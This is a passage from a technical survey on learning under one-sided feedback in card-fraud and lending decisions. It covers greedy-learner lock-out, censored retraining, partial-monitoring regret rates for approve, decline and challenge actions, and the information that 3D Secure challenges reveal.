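- One case in ten has the same features, v. The features of all other cases are at right angles to v, so their outcomes say nothing about cases like v.
- The learner begins with a warm start of n randomly drawn cases with known outcomes, which together cover every direction of the feature space. Of these, n′ have features v.
- Cases with features v are worth accepting, but only just. Their expected value is c + τ, where τ is at most 1/√n′.

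Under these conditions, the greedy learner's expected total loss after T rounds is at least proportional to (T − n)τ.

No other case overlaps with v, so the model's prediction for v is the average of the n′ recorded values. That average is normally distributed around c + τ with a standard deviation of 1/√n′. Since τ is at most one standard deviation, the average falls below c with a probability of at least 16% (the proof uses a looser bound of 1/10). When that happens, the learner rejects every later case with features v, so it gets no outcomes that could change the average. Such a case arrives once in ten rounds and each rejection loses τ, so the 1/10 bound gives an expected loss of at least τ/100 per round.

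The warm start narrows the range of groups at risk but doesn't prevent this. With 100 starting cases from a group, the error in its average is about 0.1, so groups within 0.1 of the cut-off are at risk. With 10,000 cases, the error is about 0.01. A larger starting sample reduces the loss per case, but if its size is fixed, the total loss still grows in proportion to the number of cases. A sample that grows with the total number of cases, T, does better. Jiang and colleagues show that a learner can accept everything for about the first T^(2/3) cases, then fix its rule, and keep its total loss to roughly that order.

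They found the same lock-out when the learner chose its model by directly minimising the decision loss. In a simulation of the theorem's example with 20 features, the greedy learner's average loss per round did not fall, while that of their own algorithm, which favours accepting uncertain cases, shrank towards zero.

The theorem depends on a group that shares nothing with the others, which is rare in real data. Jiang and colleagues also tested the greedy rule on ten public datasets, hiding the outcomes of the cases it rejected. With logistic regression and a cut-off at the median, the greedy rule's total loss on German credit data was 35.7, against 20.3 for their algorithm. On a bank's marketing data, both had a loss of 23.2. With linear regression on the same marketing data, the greedy rule's loss was 164, against 75 for their algorithm. They tuned a constant in their algorithm on each dataset,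 which favors it slightly, but the size of the gap clearly varies with the data and the model.

### Retraining on the wrong evidence

Retraining can also turn a small error into the largest possible one. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which nine in ten loan applicants have x = −1, one in ten have x = +1, and all would repay. The lender's model has a single weight θ, ranging from 0 to some maximum B. It predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts an applicant when θx is at least 0.

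With every outcome visible, the average training loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1, which is positive for every allowed θ, so the best weight is θ = 0, at which the lender accepts everyone.

Now suppose the lender starts with any weight above 0. It rejects the applicants with x = −1 and sees outcomes only for those with x = +1, who all repay. On their records the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining sets θ to B. This single step moves the model as far from the best weight as the allowed range permits, and further retraining keeps it there.

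When B = 3, the model gives 90% of applicants a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The training loss on accepted applicants is 0.05, which looks much better than the 0.69 that the best weight would score. Over all applicants, the loss has risen to 2.75.

The example is extreme partly because the model is too simple. With one weight and no constant term, it can't predict repayment for both kinds of applicant, and even the best weight gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. But the applicants do not change in response to the model, and the outcomes contain no noise, so neither strategic behaviour nor bad luck causes the error. Valdrighi and colleagues respond with a retraining method that assumes near-worst outcomes for rejected applicants.

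Some fraud teams add the cases they block to the training data as confirmed frauds, which is worse than leaving them out. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) call this common practice and measure its effect using more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large retail bank. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. The team set each model's threshold to flag 5% of honest applicants, a limit banks usually require. At those rates, about five honest applicants are flagged for every fraudster, so most of the applications labeled as confirmed frauds in the next round of training are honest.

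They retrained four times, moving forward a month each time. On validation data with the same false labels, the models always appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. Measured against the true labels, the share of honest older applicants flagged rose from 8% to 30%, and the share for younger applicants ended at 15%. The gap between the two age groups still tended to widen when each had its own threshold. Dropping earlier training data seemed to bring the apparent and true rates closer together but made the disparity between age groups worse.

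### Persistent refusal and why it is hard to see

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, examine groups that a system refuses in every period of its use, however often it retrains. They call this "censoring", a narrower term than policy-induced censorship because it covers only cases whose outcomes are never observed. Persistent refusal can be correct, for example when all the refused loan applicants would have defaulted, but the lender's records look the same when it is wrong.

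They describe four ways it can begin, none of which requires a bad learning algorithm. The starting data may leave out a group's good outcomes. The lender may tighten its threshold once, in a recession for example, and never again see outcomes for a group. The features may change, as when applicants no longer have to report home ownership. Or the labels may be noisy for some groups. In their example, 70 of 100 applicants would repay, but 40% of the good outcomes are recorded as bad. The recorded repayment rate is therefore 42%, so a lender that requires at least 50% refuses the whole group.

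Refusal can also keep an applicant's record from improving. Someone without a credit history who cannot get a loan has no way to build a history, so the features that led to the refusal stay the same. Chien and colleagues put the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million.

One simulation included both faulty and healthy systems to test whether a lender could detect the problem. The systems were compared by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A lender can measure AUC only on the cases it has labels for, but the simulation also allowed it to be measured on everyone.

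| What went wrong | System | AUC the lender can measure | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data lacked a group's good outcomes | Faulty | 0.811 | 0.660 |
| | Healthy | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| One-off change of threshold | Faulty | 0.790 | 0.638 |
| | Healthy | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Group's features shifted | Faulty | 0.787 | 0.614 |
| | Healthy | 0.756 | 0.756 |

In all three comparisons, the faulty system looked better than the healthy one when each was judged by its own data. In the first comparison, the refused group made up 15% of the population and had an approval rate of zero in every period.

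A bank's accounts can be misleading in the same way. Suppose it approves 100,000 payments: 98,000 with a fraud rate of 0.2% and 2,000 from the merchant type with a rate of 5%. It records 196 + 100 = 296 frauds, which cost 29,600. If it then blocks the merchant type, recorded fraud falls to 196 cases, which cost 19,600. The bank appears to have saved 10,000, but it has also turned away 1,900 honest customers, and its fraud figures don't include the 19,000 this cost.

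The main experiments in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* used eight simulated populations with different links between features and outcomes, and repeated each simulation ten times. Retraining alone never fixed persistent refusal. In one population the system approved 0.4% of applications from the refused group, compared with 65.5% for a system that began with representative data. Other checks, such as whether predicted probabilities matched observed rates, showed little difference between the visible cases and the whole population. The experiments created the problem deliberately, by deleting every good outcome of one group from the starting data. They are good evidence that retraining does not cure persistent refusal, but they don't measure how common it is in real systems.

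### When greedy learning recovers

A greedy rule can correct a wrong decline if it keeps approving some cases that resemble the declined ones. Suppose the log-odds of fraud are

−6 + 0.002 × amount + w,

where the amount is in dollars and w is an extra risk for payments to a new type of merchant. The cut-off probability of 1/11 corresponds to log-odds of −2.30. If the true w is 1, the bank should approve payments to these merchants up to about 1,350 dollars. Suppose its estimate is 2, so it approves them only up to about 850. It wrongly declines the payments in between, but it keeps approving smaller ones, whose outcomes pull the estimate back towards 1.

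If early bad luck puts the estimate at 4, even the smallest payment has log-odds of −2, so the bank declines them all. The estimate then stays at 4, however many payments the bank approves elsewhere.

This extrapolation relies on the formula being right, and in particular on w having the same effect on small payments as on large ones.

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, work out how much variation in the options' features is enough for a greedy learner. In each round, the learner chooses among k options, each described by d features, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features. An adversary picks the features, and then random normal noise with standard deviation σ shifts each one. If all options share the same weights, a greedy learner with no starting data has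 regret of at most about √(Td)/σ² after T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, but halving σ quadruples the bound.

The argument depends on a condition called diversity, which means that the features vary in every direction even among the options the learner chooses. Each choice then improves the estimate of every weight. The error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, so the total error over T rounds grows like √T.

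If each option has its own weights, diversity is not enough, because the estimate for an option does not improve if the learner never chooses it. Kannan and colleagues therefore add a second condition: when an option is best, it is sometimes best by a clear margin, so a roughly correct estimate is enough to choose it. They also need a warm start for every option, whose size depends on σ and the other constants but not on T. They prove that without the warm start, regret grows linearly with constant probability on some simple problems.

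Payments are closer to this harder case, because a bank learns nothing in the rounds when it declines.

The literature on one-sided decisions began with a problem that Woodroofe posed in 1979. One option, like declining a payment, has a known reward that can be set to zero. The other gives a reward of X − θ plus noise, where X is a feature that the learner sees beforehand and θ is unknown, so the learner should choose it when X is above θ. Payments fit this form if the bank measures everything relative to declining, which doesn't change the regret. Approving an honest payment then gains 10, approving a fraud loses 100, and declining gives 0 whether or not anyone sees the outcome.

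Woodroofe showed that the greedy rule is close to optimal when the future counts almost as much as the present. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009), in *Woodroofe's one-armed bandit problem revisited*, attribute this to the assumption that the learner knows θ lies within some interval, while X can take any value. Some cases are therefore certain to be worth accepting. The greedy rule always accepts them, and each one improves the estimate of θ for the others.

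Without that assumption, they could not prove that the greedy rule does as well as possible, and in simulations it did worse than two rules that deliberately accept some extra cases. In one of the simulations, X was spread evenly between −1 and 1, θ was 0 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. A greedy rule that begins with one accepted case has a 16% chance of estimating θ to be above 1. No later X can exceed that estimate, so the rule never accepts another case. This is consistent with Goldenshluger and Zeevi's 500 runs, in which many very poor runs pulled down the greedy rule's average.

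Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for when a greedy learner succeeds, assuming it has a finite list of possible models that includes the true one. The learner succeeds from any starting data if, for every inferior policy, knowing that policy's exact expected rewards is enough to show that it is inferior. Its regret then grows only logarithmically. Otherwise the list contains a decoy, a false model under which some inferior policy would be best and would have the same expected rewards as it really does. With some starting data, the greedy learner then has a positive chance, which can be very small, of settling on that policy forever, because nothing it observes contradicts the decoy. When the condition holds, any sensible algorithm would also succeed.

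For the merchant type with 5% fraud, the inferior policy is to decline its payments. Declining pays 0 whether the fraud rate is 5% or 15%, so a model with a 15% rate is a decoy unless the outcomes of approved payments rule it out. Those outcomes can rule it out if a formula links the merchant type to approved payments. They usually can't if the only assumption is that similar payments have similar fraud rates, and Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist for almost every problem under this weaker assumption. Their positive result for weighted-sum models doesn't apply here, because it requires the features of each option to vary in every direction and declining has no features that vary.

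Fraud strains these conditions further because thieves adapt. Kannan and colleagues analyze an adversary that controls the features but can't change the weights linking them to rewards or cancel the random noise. Thieves, however, can change what a feature means by copying honest customers, and features such as country or merchant type don't receive small random shifts. Pombal and colleagues simulated adaptation by adding two artificial features that exposed fraud in one group during training but became useless afterwards. The models that had looked best relied on those features and neglected other useful signals, so they were no longer the best after the change.

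One-sided feedback makes such changes accumulate. If thieves move into a merchant type that the bank approves, the bank soon sees losses and a greedy rule blocks the type. If the thieves later move on, the records don't show that they have left. Suppose the fraud rate falls back to 1%. Approving a payment would now cost 1 on average and declining it 9.9, so the block wastes 8.9 per payment. Each new attack can add another merchant type to the blocked list.

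## The least regret possible with approve, decline and challenge

A greedy rule's regret can grow in proportion to the number of payments. A more careful rule can do better, but how much better depends on which actions the bank has and what each one reveals. This is easiest to see without features, in a single group of payments with one fraud rate, p, that the bank does not know.

### The payment game in two tables

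Partial monitoring is the branch of learning theory that covers repeated decisions in which the learner may not observe its own losses. It models each problem as a game with a loss matrix and a feedback matrix, each with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. In each round, the learner picks a row and the environment picks a column. The learner incurs the loss at that position in the loss matrix and observes only the corresponding entry in the feedback matrix. It knows both matrices from the start but not which columns the environment will pick.

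With the costs used so far, the payment game looks like this:

| Action | Loss if fraudulent | Loss if honest | Feedback if fraudulent | Feedback if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 0 | "fraud" | "honest" |
| Challenge | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Decline | 0 | 10 | – | – |

A dash means the bank observes the same thing whichever outcome is true. The challenge row has dashes because we assume for now that a challenge reveals nothing about the payer.

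Approving is best when the fraud rate is below 2%, challenging when it is from 2% to 80%, and declining when it is above 80%. Two actions are neighbours if the ranges where they are best share a border, so approve and challenge are neighbours at 2%, and challenge and decline at 80%. Approve and decline are neighbours only if the bank cannot challenge, and their border is then the 1/11 cut-off.

Neighbours matter because an action that is not the best always has a neighbour that is cheaper. To find the best action, the learner only has to compare neighbours, which means estimating the difference between their losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, call a pair of actions a and b globally observable if there is a way of scoring the feedback, v, that reproduces this difference for every outcome y:

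Σ v(c, Φ(c, y)) = L(a, y) − L(b, y).

Here L is the loss matrix, Φ is the feedback matrix, and the sum runs over all actions c. Two neighbouring actions are locally observable if the scores can be zero for every action except those two and any others that are equally good at their border. A game has either property if all its neighbouring pairs have it.

Approving costs 98 more than challenging if the payment is fraudulent and 2 less if it is honest. If the bank scores each approved fraud as 98 and each approved honest payment as −2, the average score estimates how much more approving costs than challenging. This estimate uses only the feedback from approving, so approve and challenge are a locally observable pair.

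Challenging costs 2 more than declining if the payment is fraudulent and 8 less if it is honest. Neither action's feedback depends on whether the payment is fraudulent, so any scores assigned to that feedback add up to the same number in both cases, and that number can't be both 2 and −8. The bank can get the right scores only by approving payments, which is a very bad choice at a fraud rate of 80%. The pair is therefore globally but not locally observable.

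### Four possible growth rates

The minimax regret of a game is the regret of the best possible method on the sequence of outcomes that is worst for it. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, showed that for almost all games with two outcomes, the minimax regret grows with the horizon T in one of only four ways. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for every game with finitely many actions and outcomes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is:

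| Class | Minimax regret | Condition | Payment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is never worse than the others | Merchants bear all fraud losses, so the bank approves everything |
| Easy | √T | Locally observable | Approve or decline |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Globally but not locally observable | Approve, decline, or a challenge that reveals nothing |
| Hopeless | T | Not globally observable | Decline, or a challenge that reveals nothing |

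The last row could describe a bank that must demand proof of identity for every payment it does not decline. Because it never approves a payment outright, it never learns whether p is above or below 80%. Its best protection is to challenge 80% of payments at random and decline the rest, which leaves a worst-case average regret of 1.6 per payment however much data it collects. If every payment is honest, this policy costs 1.6 more per payment than challenging them all, and if every payment is fraudulent, it costs 1.6 more than declining them all.

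Antos and colleagues give a test for whether a game with two outcomes is hard. It removes every action that is never the best choice and orders the rest by their loss on fraud. The game is hard if two adjacent actions both reveal nothing while some other action reveals the outcome. In the payment game the order is decline, challenge, approve. If a challenge reveals nothing, the game is hard, because declining also reveals nothing and approving reveals the outcome. Antos and colleagues did not study card payments, but their theorem needs only the loss and feedback tables.

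These are the only possible rates because the game has finitely many actions and outcomes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) cites a result that every exponent from 1/2 to 1 is possible with infinitely many outcomes. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that games still divide into easy and hard when the learner sees features before deciding, although regret then also depends on the class of rules.

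### Approve or decline

Suppose the bank can only approve or decline, and each payment is fraudulent with probability p, independently of the others. The gap between the two actions is

Δ = |100p − 10(1 − p)| = |110p − 10|.

If p is below 1/11, the bank should approve, and approving also reveals the outcome, so it learns at no extra cost. Learning is expensive when the bank should decline a group, because each approval then costs Δ more than declining. Relative to declining, approving costs 100 for a fraud and −10 for an honest payment, and this cost has a standard deviation of about 32 when p is near 1/11. After n approvals, the error in the average cost is about 32/√n, so the bank needs roughly (32/Δ)² approvals to detect a gap of Δ.

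It also needs to be nearly certain before it stops approving a group. Shutting out a good group adds Δ of regret on every later payment, so the chance of that mistake should be no more than about 1 in T. Reaching that certainty multiplies the number of approvals needed by a factor that grows like log T.

Suppose the bank handles a million payments. It approves every payment until its records would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of arising in a group exactly at the cut-off, then declines the rest. The figures below ignore a small allowance for checking the records repeatedly.

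| True fraud rate | Extra cost per approval | Approvals before the bank stops | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.50 | 770 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 9.5% | 0.45 | 138,000 | 62,000 |
| 9.2% | 0.12 | All 1,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 9.1% | 0.01 | All 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The total rises as the group's fraud rate gets closer to the cut-off, because the bank needs more approvals to be sure which action is better. It then falls, because a mistake hardly matters when the two actions cost nearly the same. The total peaks at about 166,000, when the fraud rate is just above 9.2%.

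Regret is proportional to (log T)/Δ if the policy finds out which action is better, and to ΔT if it never does. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) uses this argument for locally observable games in general. Leaving out the logarithm, the smaller of 1/Δ and ΔT is never more than √T, whatever the gap Δ is. With a hundred times as many payments, the peak regret in the example rises only about 11.5 times, to 1.9 million, so the average per payment falls from 0.17 to 0.02.

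No method can improve on √T. Antos and colleagues prove this by considering two fraud rates, one on each side of the border, that are too close for T observations to tell apart. With a million payments, a bank can estimate a fraud rate near 1/11 to within about 0.03 percentage points. If the rate is that close to the border, any method will sometimes make the wrong choice, which loses about 0.03 per payment, or 30,000 in total. The argument applies even when the learner sees every outcome. So when the bank can only approve or decline, hiding the outcomes of declined payments multiplies regret by at most a constant and some logarithmic factors.

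The greedy rules of the previous section failed because they stopped approving after seeing only weak evidence, when they could have gathered more by continuing to approve. Approving is also one of the two candidate actions, so each test adds only the gap between their expected rewards to the regret, and that gap is small whenever the decision is hard.

Antos and colleagues prove the √T rate even when the fraud rate changes arbitrarily over time. The bank must then keep approving some payments at random, because a group that was bad last month may be good now. In their method, the probability of a revealing action never falls below 1/√T, which is one payment in a thousand when T is a million. They assume that the sequence of outcomes is fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover thieves who watch which payments get through and adjust.

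### Adding a challenge that hides the outcome

Now suppose the bank can also challenge payments, and again that this reveals nothing. The border at 2% adds no difficulty because approving is one of the two best actions there. At the 80% border, challenging and declining both cost 2 on average, while approving costs 80. Each approval made to learn therefore costs 78 more than a challenge, however close challenging and declining are in cost.

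Suppose the bank approves the first m payments, estimates the fraud rate, and then picks challenge or decline for the rest. Near 80%, the error in its estimate is about 0.4/√m. If the true rate differs from 80% by ε, the wrong choice costs 10ε per payment. A larger ε makes the mistake more expensive but less likely, and at the worst value of ε the expected cost is about 0.68/√m per payment. The total is then about

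78m + 0.68 T/√m.

More approvals raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest, at about 6.2 T^(2/3), when m is about 0.027 T^(2/3). For a million payments, 267 approvals add 21,000 to the regret and wrong choices add 42,000, for a total of about 62,000. If each challenge had revealed the outcome, regret near this border would have been around 4√T, or 4,000.

Plans cleverer than approving the first m payments still can't make regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3). In the proof by Antos and colleagues, the fraud rate is either ε above or ε below the border. The learner can find out which only by approving payments, and it needs about 1/ε² approvals. If it makes that many, each adds a fixed amount to its regret, so the total is proportional to 1/ε². If it makes far fewer, it is nearly as likely to be wrong as right about the rate, and its regret is proportional to εT. Setting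 ε to T^(−1/3) makes both amounts proportional to T^(2/3).

A bank with a silent challenge is still better off than one without it. In a group with a 9.2% fraud rate, a bank that can only approve or decline loses about 9 per payment even if it always makes the right choice, whereas challenging costs 2. Over a million payments, that saves about 7 million. Regret can grow faster with the challenge because it is measured against a benchmark that includes a better action. The bank is no worse off, since it can always ignore the challenge. The exponents don't determine how large regret is at a particular horizon. In this example, regret in the hard game is 62,000, below the 166,000 peak in the easy game, and it becomes the larger of the two only at around a billion payments.

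Common learning methods fail at the 80% border because they stop approving. One widely used family of rules is optimistic, meaning that each rule picks the action that would be best if the uncertain quantities were as favourable as the data allow. At the 1/11 cut-off, an optimistic rule sometimes approves because approving might be best. Once the data show that p is near 80%, no plausible value of p makes approving best, so the rule stops approving and never learns which side of the border p is on. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, note that optimism is not enough to make average regret shrink in every game. Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses a random mixture of actions that minimises the squared expected regret divided by the expected gain in information. It achieves close to the best possible rate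 in all four classes.

Approving until the evidence is conclusive is the opposite mistake, and a worse one. If the true rate is 79%, a bank with a million payments would need about 45,000 approvals to be as sure as in the earlier table. At 77 extra each, those approvals would cost 3.4 million to settle a choice worth at most 100,000. If the rate is exactly 80%, the bank would never settle the question and would lose 78 on every payment. The algorithm that Bartók and colleagues propose avoids this by limiting how often it uses an expensive action purely for information. The limit grows roughly as T^(2/3).

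Their algorithm also does better when the fraud rate is far from the troublesome border. If p is 50%, about 60 approvals are enough to rule out both borders with a one-in-a-million chance of error, at a total cost of about 3,000. Bartók and colleagues prove that regret in a hard game grows only like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, if the outcome rates stay away from the borders between neighbours that are not locally observable. The algorithm doesn't need to know this in advance. In simulations of a seller setting prices, also a hard game, it did much better than an older algorithm when the buyers' behaviour was far from such borders and slightly worse when it was close.

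With these costs, the T^(2/3) result therefore matters mostly for groups with extreme fraud rates. Few kinds of payment have a fraud rate near 80%.

### How the costs decide the class

The border moves when the costs do. Let F be the cost of a missed fraud, H the cost of a wrong decline and K the cost of a challenge. Without challenges, the cut-off is H/(F + H), where approving and declining each cost FH/(F + H) on average. A challenge is useful at some fraud rate only if it costs less than this:

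K < FH/(F + H), or equivalently K/F + K/H < 1.

With F = 100 and H = 10, the limit is 9.09. A challenge that costs more than this is never the best choice, so the game reduces to approve or decline and is easy. If a silent challenge costs more than 0 but less than 9.09, the game is hard. If a challenge is free, the game is trivial, because the bank can challenge everything and lose nothing.

Approving and challenging cost the same at p = K/F, and challenging and declining cost the same at p = 1 − K/H. If a challenge costs 8 instead of 2, the upper border falls from 80% to 20%, and the lower one is at 8%. A 20% fraud rate is much more plausible than 80%, but approving at 20% costs only 12 more than challenging. If a challenge costs 9, the borders are at 9% and 10%, and approving at the upper one costs 1 more than challenging. As challenges get more expensive, the troublesome upper border becomes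 more relevant, but the extra cost of approving to learn falls, and the difficulty disappears as the cost of a challenge reaches 9.09.

Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a spam filter in which a low loss for the middle option makes learning easier, not harder. The filter can label a message as spam, label it as not spam, or answer "don't know". A wrong label has a loss of 1, and "don't know" has a loss of c but may reveal the correct label. If c is above 1/2, "don't know" never has the lowest expected loss, so the two labels, which give no information, are neighbours and regret grows like T^(2/3). If c is between 0 and 1/2, "don't know" lies between them and regret grows like √T. The middle option helps here because it is the one that gives information. In the payment game, approving gives the information, and a challenge with a low loss makes learning harder because it separates approve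 from decline.

The payment game's feedback graph leads to nearly the same answer. The graph has an arrow from each action to every action whose cost it reveals. Alon and colleagues call an action strongly observable if it has an arrow to itself or receives arrows from all the other actions, and weakly observable if it receives at least one arrow but meets neither condition. Regret grows like √T if every action is strongly observable, like T^(2/3) if every action is observable but at least one only weakly, and like T if some action receives no arrow. When the bank can only approve or decline, decline is strongly observable because it receives an arrow from approve, the only other action. Adding a silent challenge makes decline only weakly observable, because challenge has no arrow to decline, and the rate changes to T^(2/3).

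A learner can therefore sometimes do without seeing its own loss. Alon and colleagues imagine a police officer who stands in one place each day and later reads a report of the crimes committed elsewhere. The officer never learns whether standing there prevented a crime, yet the regret grows at the same rate as with full feedback, because standing anywhere else would have revealed whether a crime happened at that place.

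The rate from the graph covers any losses the environment might assign, so it is still T^(2/3) when a challenge costs 9.50 and would never be the right choice. The partial-monitoring classification uses the actual costs.

### A challenge with a noisy answer

In a real challenge, the bank sees whether the payer completes the check. Suppose honest customers pass 95% of the time and thieves pass 10% of the time, and keep the flat cost of 2 for now. The bank can then compare challenging with declining without approving anything. It scores each pass as −8.6 and each failure as 3.2. The average score is 0.1 × (−8.6) + 0.9 × 3.2 ≈ 2 for a fraudulent payment and 0.95 × (−8.6) + 0.05 × 3.2 ≈ −8 for an honest one. These averages are the differences in loss between challenging and declining, so the game is locally observable and regret grows like √T.

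The noise in challenge results makes the constant in the regret larger. Let a be the pass rate for honest customers and b the pass rate for thieves. The overall pass rate is a − (a − b)p, so the bank must divide any error in the pass rate by a − b to get the error in its estimate of p. With pass rates of 95% and 10%, about 1.7 challenges near the 80% border give as much information as one approval. The bank loses nothing extra by making these challenges, because challenging is already one of the two candidates for the best action there. If thieves pass 90% of the time, the bank needs about 205 challenges to match one approval.

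Regret near the border is roughly proportional to √T/(a − b). For a million payments, this gives a regret of about 5,000 with the good challenge and 57,000 with the poor one. Ignoring the challenge results and approving a few hundred payments gives a regret of 62,000, which is close to the figure for the poor challenge. With a weak signal, the better growth rate therefore lowers regret only when the horizon is about a million payments or more.

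Kirschner and colleagues measure this effect with what they call the alignment constant, the largest possible ratio of a squared difference in reward to the squared signal that reveals it. Their regret bound for easy games grows with its square root, which here is proportional to 1/(a − b). Di Gennaro and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the learner mostly sees the average loss of all actions, plus a small fraction ε of the chosen action's loss. The game stays locally observable unless ε is zero, because subtracting the feedback of two actions and dividing by ε gives the difference between their losses.

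### What payment challenges reveal

The usual challenge for online card payments is 3D Secure. In the current version, the merchant's page collects details of the customer's browser and device, and the card issuer uses them with the transaction data to assess the risk. If the risk looks low, the payment goes through without the customer doing anything, which amounts to an approval. Otherwise the issuer sends a one-time code to the customer's registered phone, and the payment continues only after the customer enters it.

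Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, tested what triggers each response. They made 64 purchases on two British websites with four cards, varying the price (13 or 406 dollars), the country (Britain or Germany) and whether the browser data had been altered. Changing one of these factors made a challenge five to seven times as likely, but the probability reached only 60% when the purchase came from abroad and another factor had changed. In the cards' home country, the issuers declined fewer than 5% of ordinary purchases and about 40% of those with one factor changed. About 60% of purchases from Germany failed, and nearly all did if the price was high or the browser data had been altered.

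The cards belonged to one of the researchers, so every purchase was legitimate and every refusal was a wrong decline. If a challenge cost as little and were as dependable as the 2 in the cost table suggests, issuers should have challenged most of these payments instead of declining them. The experiment is small and involves one cardholder, so it can't show how banks in general weigh declines against challenges. It also doesn't measure how often customers or thieves complete a challenge, which determines a and b.

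A one-time code checks whether the payer has the cardholder's phone, not whether the payment is honest. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, separates stolen-card fraud from scams in which the victims authorise the payments themselves, for example because someone has posed as a romantic partner or an official. Dhama does not discuss challenges, but these victims are real customers using their own devices, so they can pass about as often as other customers. In that case a and b are nearly equal, and the result gives almost no information about whether the payment is fraudulent. Dhama also describes cardholders who make a purchase themselves and later dispute it as fraud. They would pass a challenge too, and their fraud report would be false.

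A challenge's cost also depends on who passes it, because the result decides whether the payment goes through. Suppose the extra step costs the bank 2, and the bank also loses 100 when a thief passes and 10 when an honest customer fails and gives up. If 10% of thieves and 95% of honest customers pass, a challenge costs 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12 for a fraudulent payment and 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 for an honest one. Challenging is then best only at fraud rates between 2.8% and 38%, compared with 2% to 80% when the extra step is the only cost.

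Substituting these costs into the condition for a useful challenge gives

a − b > K/F + K/H,

which is 0.22 for the costs in the table. A challenge is worth using at some fraud rate only if the pass rates of honest customers and thieves differ by more than 22 percentage points. If the bank records the results, a gap that wide is also informative. On this more realistic cost model, any challenge that is worth using reveals enough to keep regret at √T. The silent challenge that makes the game hard would never be used.

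If scams make up a share s of the fraud in a group, and their victims pass the challenge as often as other customers, the gap shrinks to 0.85(1 − s). Once scams exceed about 74% of the fraud, a challenge is not worth its cost at any fraud rate.

The hard case can still arise if customers abandon the challenge and pay another way. Suppose that everyone drops out when asked for a code, honest customers switch to another card, and the bank loses only 2 each time. The challenge then works like a decline, though it costs the bank far less than refusing an honest customer. Thieves and honest customers leave the same record, so the game is the original one with a silent challenge.

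Even an informative challenge helps the bank estimate p only if the bank knows something about the pass rates. Partial monitoring assumes that the learner knows the feedback table, including how often each kind of payer passes. In the earlier example of 1,000 challenged payments, 855 went through and proved honest, ignoring errors in later fraud reports. If honest customers pass 95% of the time, then 855/0.95 = 900 of the payments were honest, and the fraud rate is 10%. This calculation does not need the thieves' pass rate.

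The estimated fraud rate is sensitive to the assumed honest pass rate, though. If the true pass rate in this group is 90%, 810 of the 900 honest payments would go through. A bank that still assumed 95% would count 853 honest customers and estimate the fraud rate at 14.7%, when it is really 10%. More challenges would not reduce that error. The bank could measure the pass rate among customers it already trusts, but honest strangers whose payments look suspicious, such as people travelling abroad without their usual phone, may well pass less often.

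## Regret for rules that use transaction features

Real rules use a payment's features to make a decision. Given a class of such rules, a bank's regret is how much worse it does than the best rule in the class. The regret depends on how rich the class is and on what the bank can assume about the payments. Some results assume nothing about where payments come from, so they hold even if an adversary picks every one. Others assume a statistical model that links features to fraud.

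Most of this work leaves out challenges and counts errors instead of costs. A wrong approval (letting a fraud through) and a wrong decline (blocking an honest payment) each count as 1.

### Approving would-be declines at random

In what learning theorists call the realizable case, one rule in the class is right about every payment, though the bank doesn't know which. With full feedback, a good learner often makes at most a fixed number of errors, because each error eliminates some of the remaining rules. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long found a general way to convert such a learner into one that works with one-sided feedback.

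Let M₊ be the largest number of wrong approvals the full-feedback learner can make on any sequence, and M₋ the largest number of wrong declines. The bank uses the learner like this:

1. If the learner would approve the payment, the bank approves it.
2. If the learner would decline the payment, the bank approves it anyway with probability r, and otherwise declines it.
3. After every approval, the bank passes the payment and its outcome to the learner. After a decline it passes on nothing, and the learner stays as it was.

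The learner therefore works through a shorter sequence that contains only the approved payments. Its limits M₊ and M₋ hold for any sequence, so they hold for this one. The bank's errors have three sources:

- The learner's own wrong approvals add at most M₊.
- The random approvals add at most rT on average, where T is the number of payments.
- Some wrong declines go undetected. Each time the learner would decline an honest payment, the bank finds out with probability r, so it takes 1/r such payments on average to correct the learner once. After M₋ corrections the learner has no wrong declines left to make, so at most M₋/r go undetected on average.

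The total is at most M₊ + rT + M₋/r. A larger r raises the middle term and lowers the last one, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal, at r = √(M₋/T). Each is then √(T·M₋), so the bound is

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

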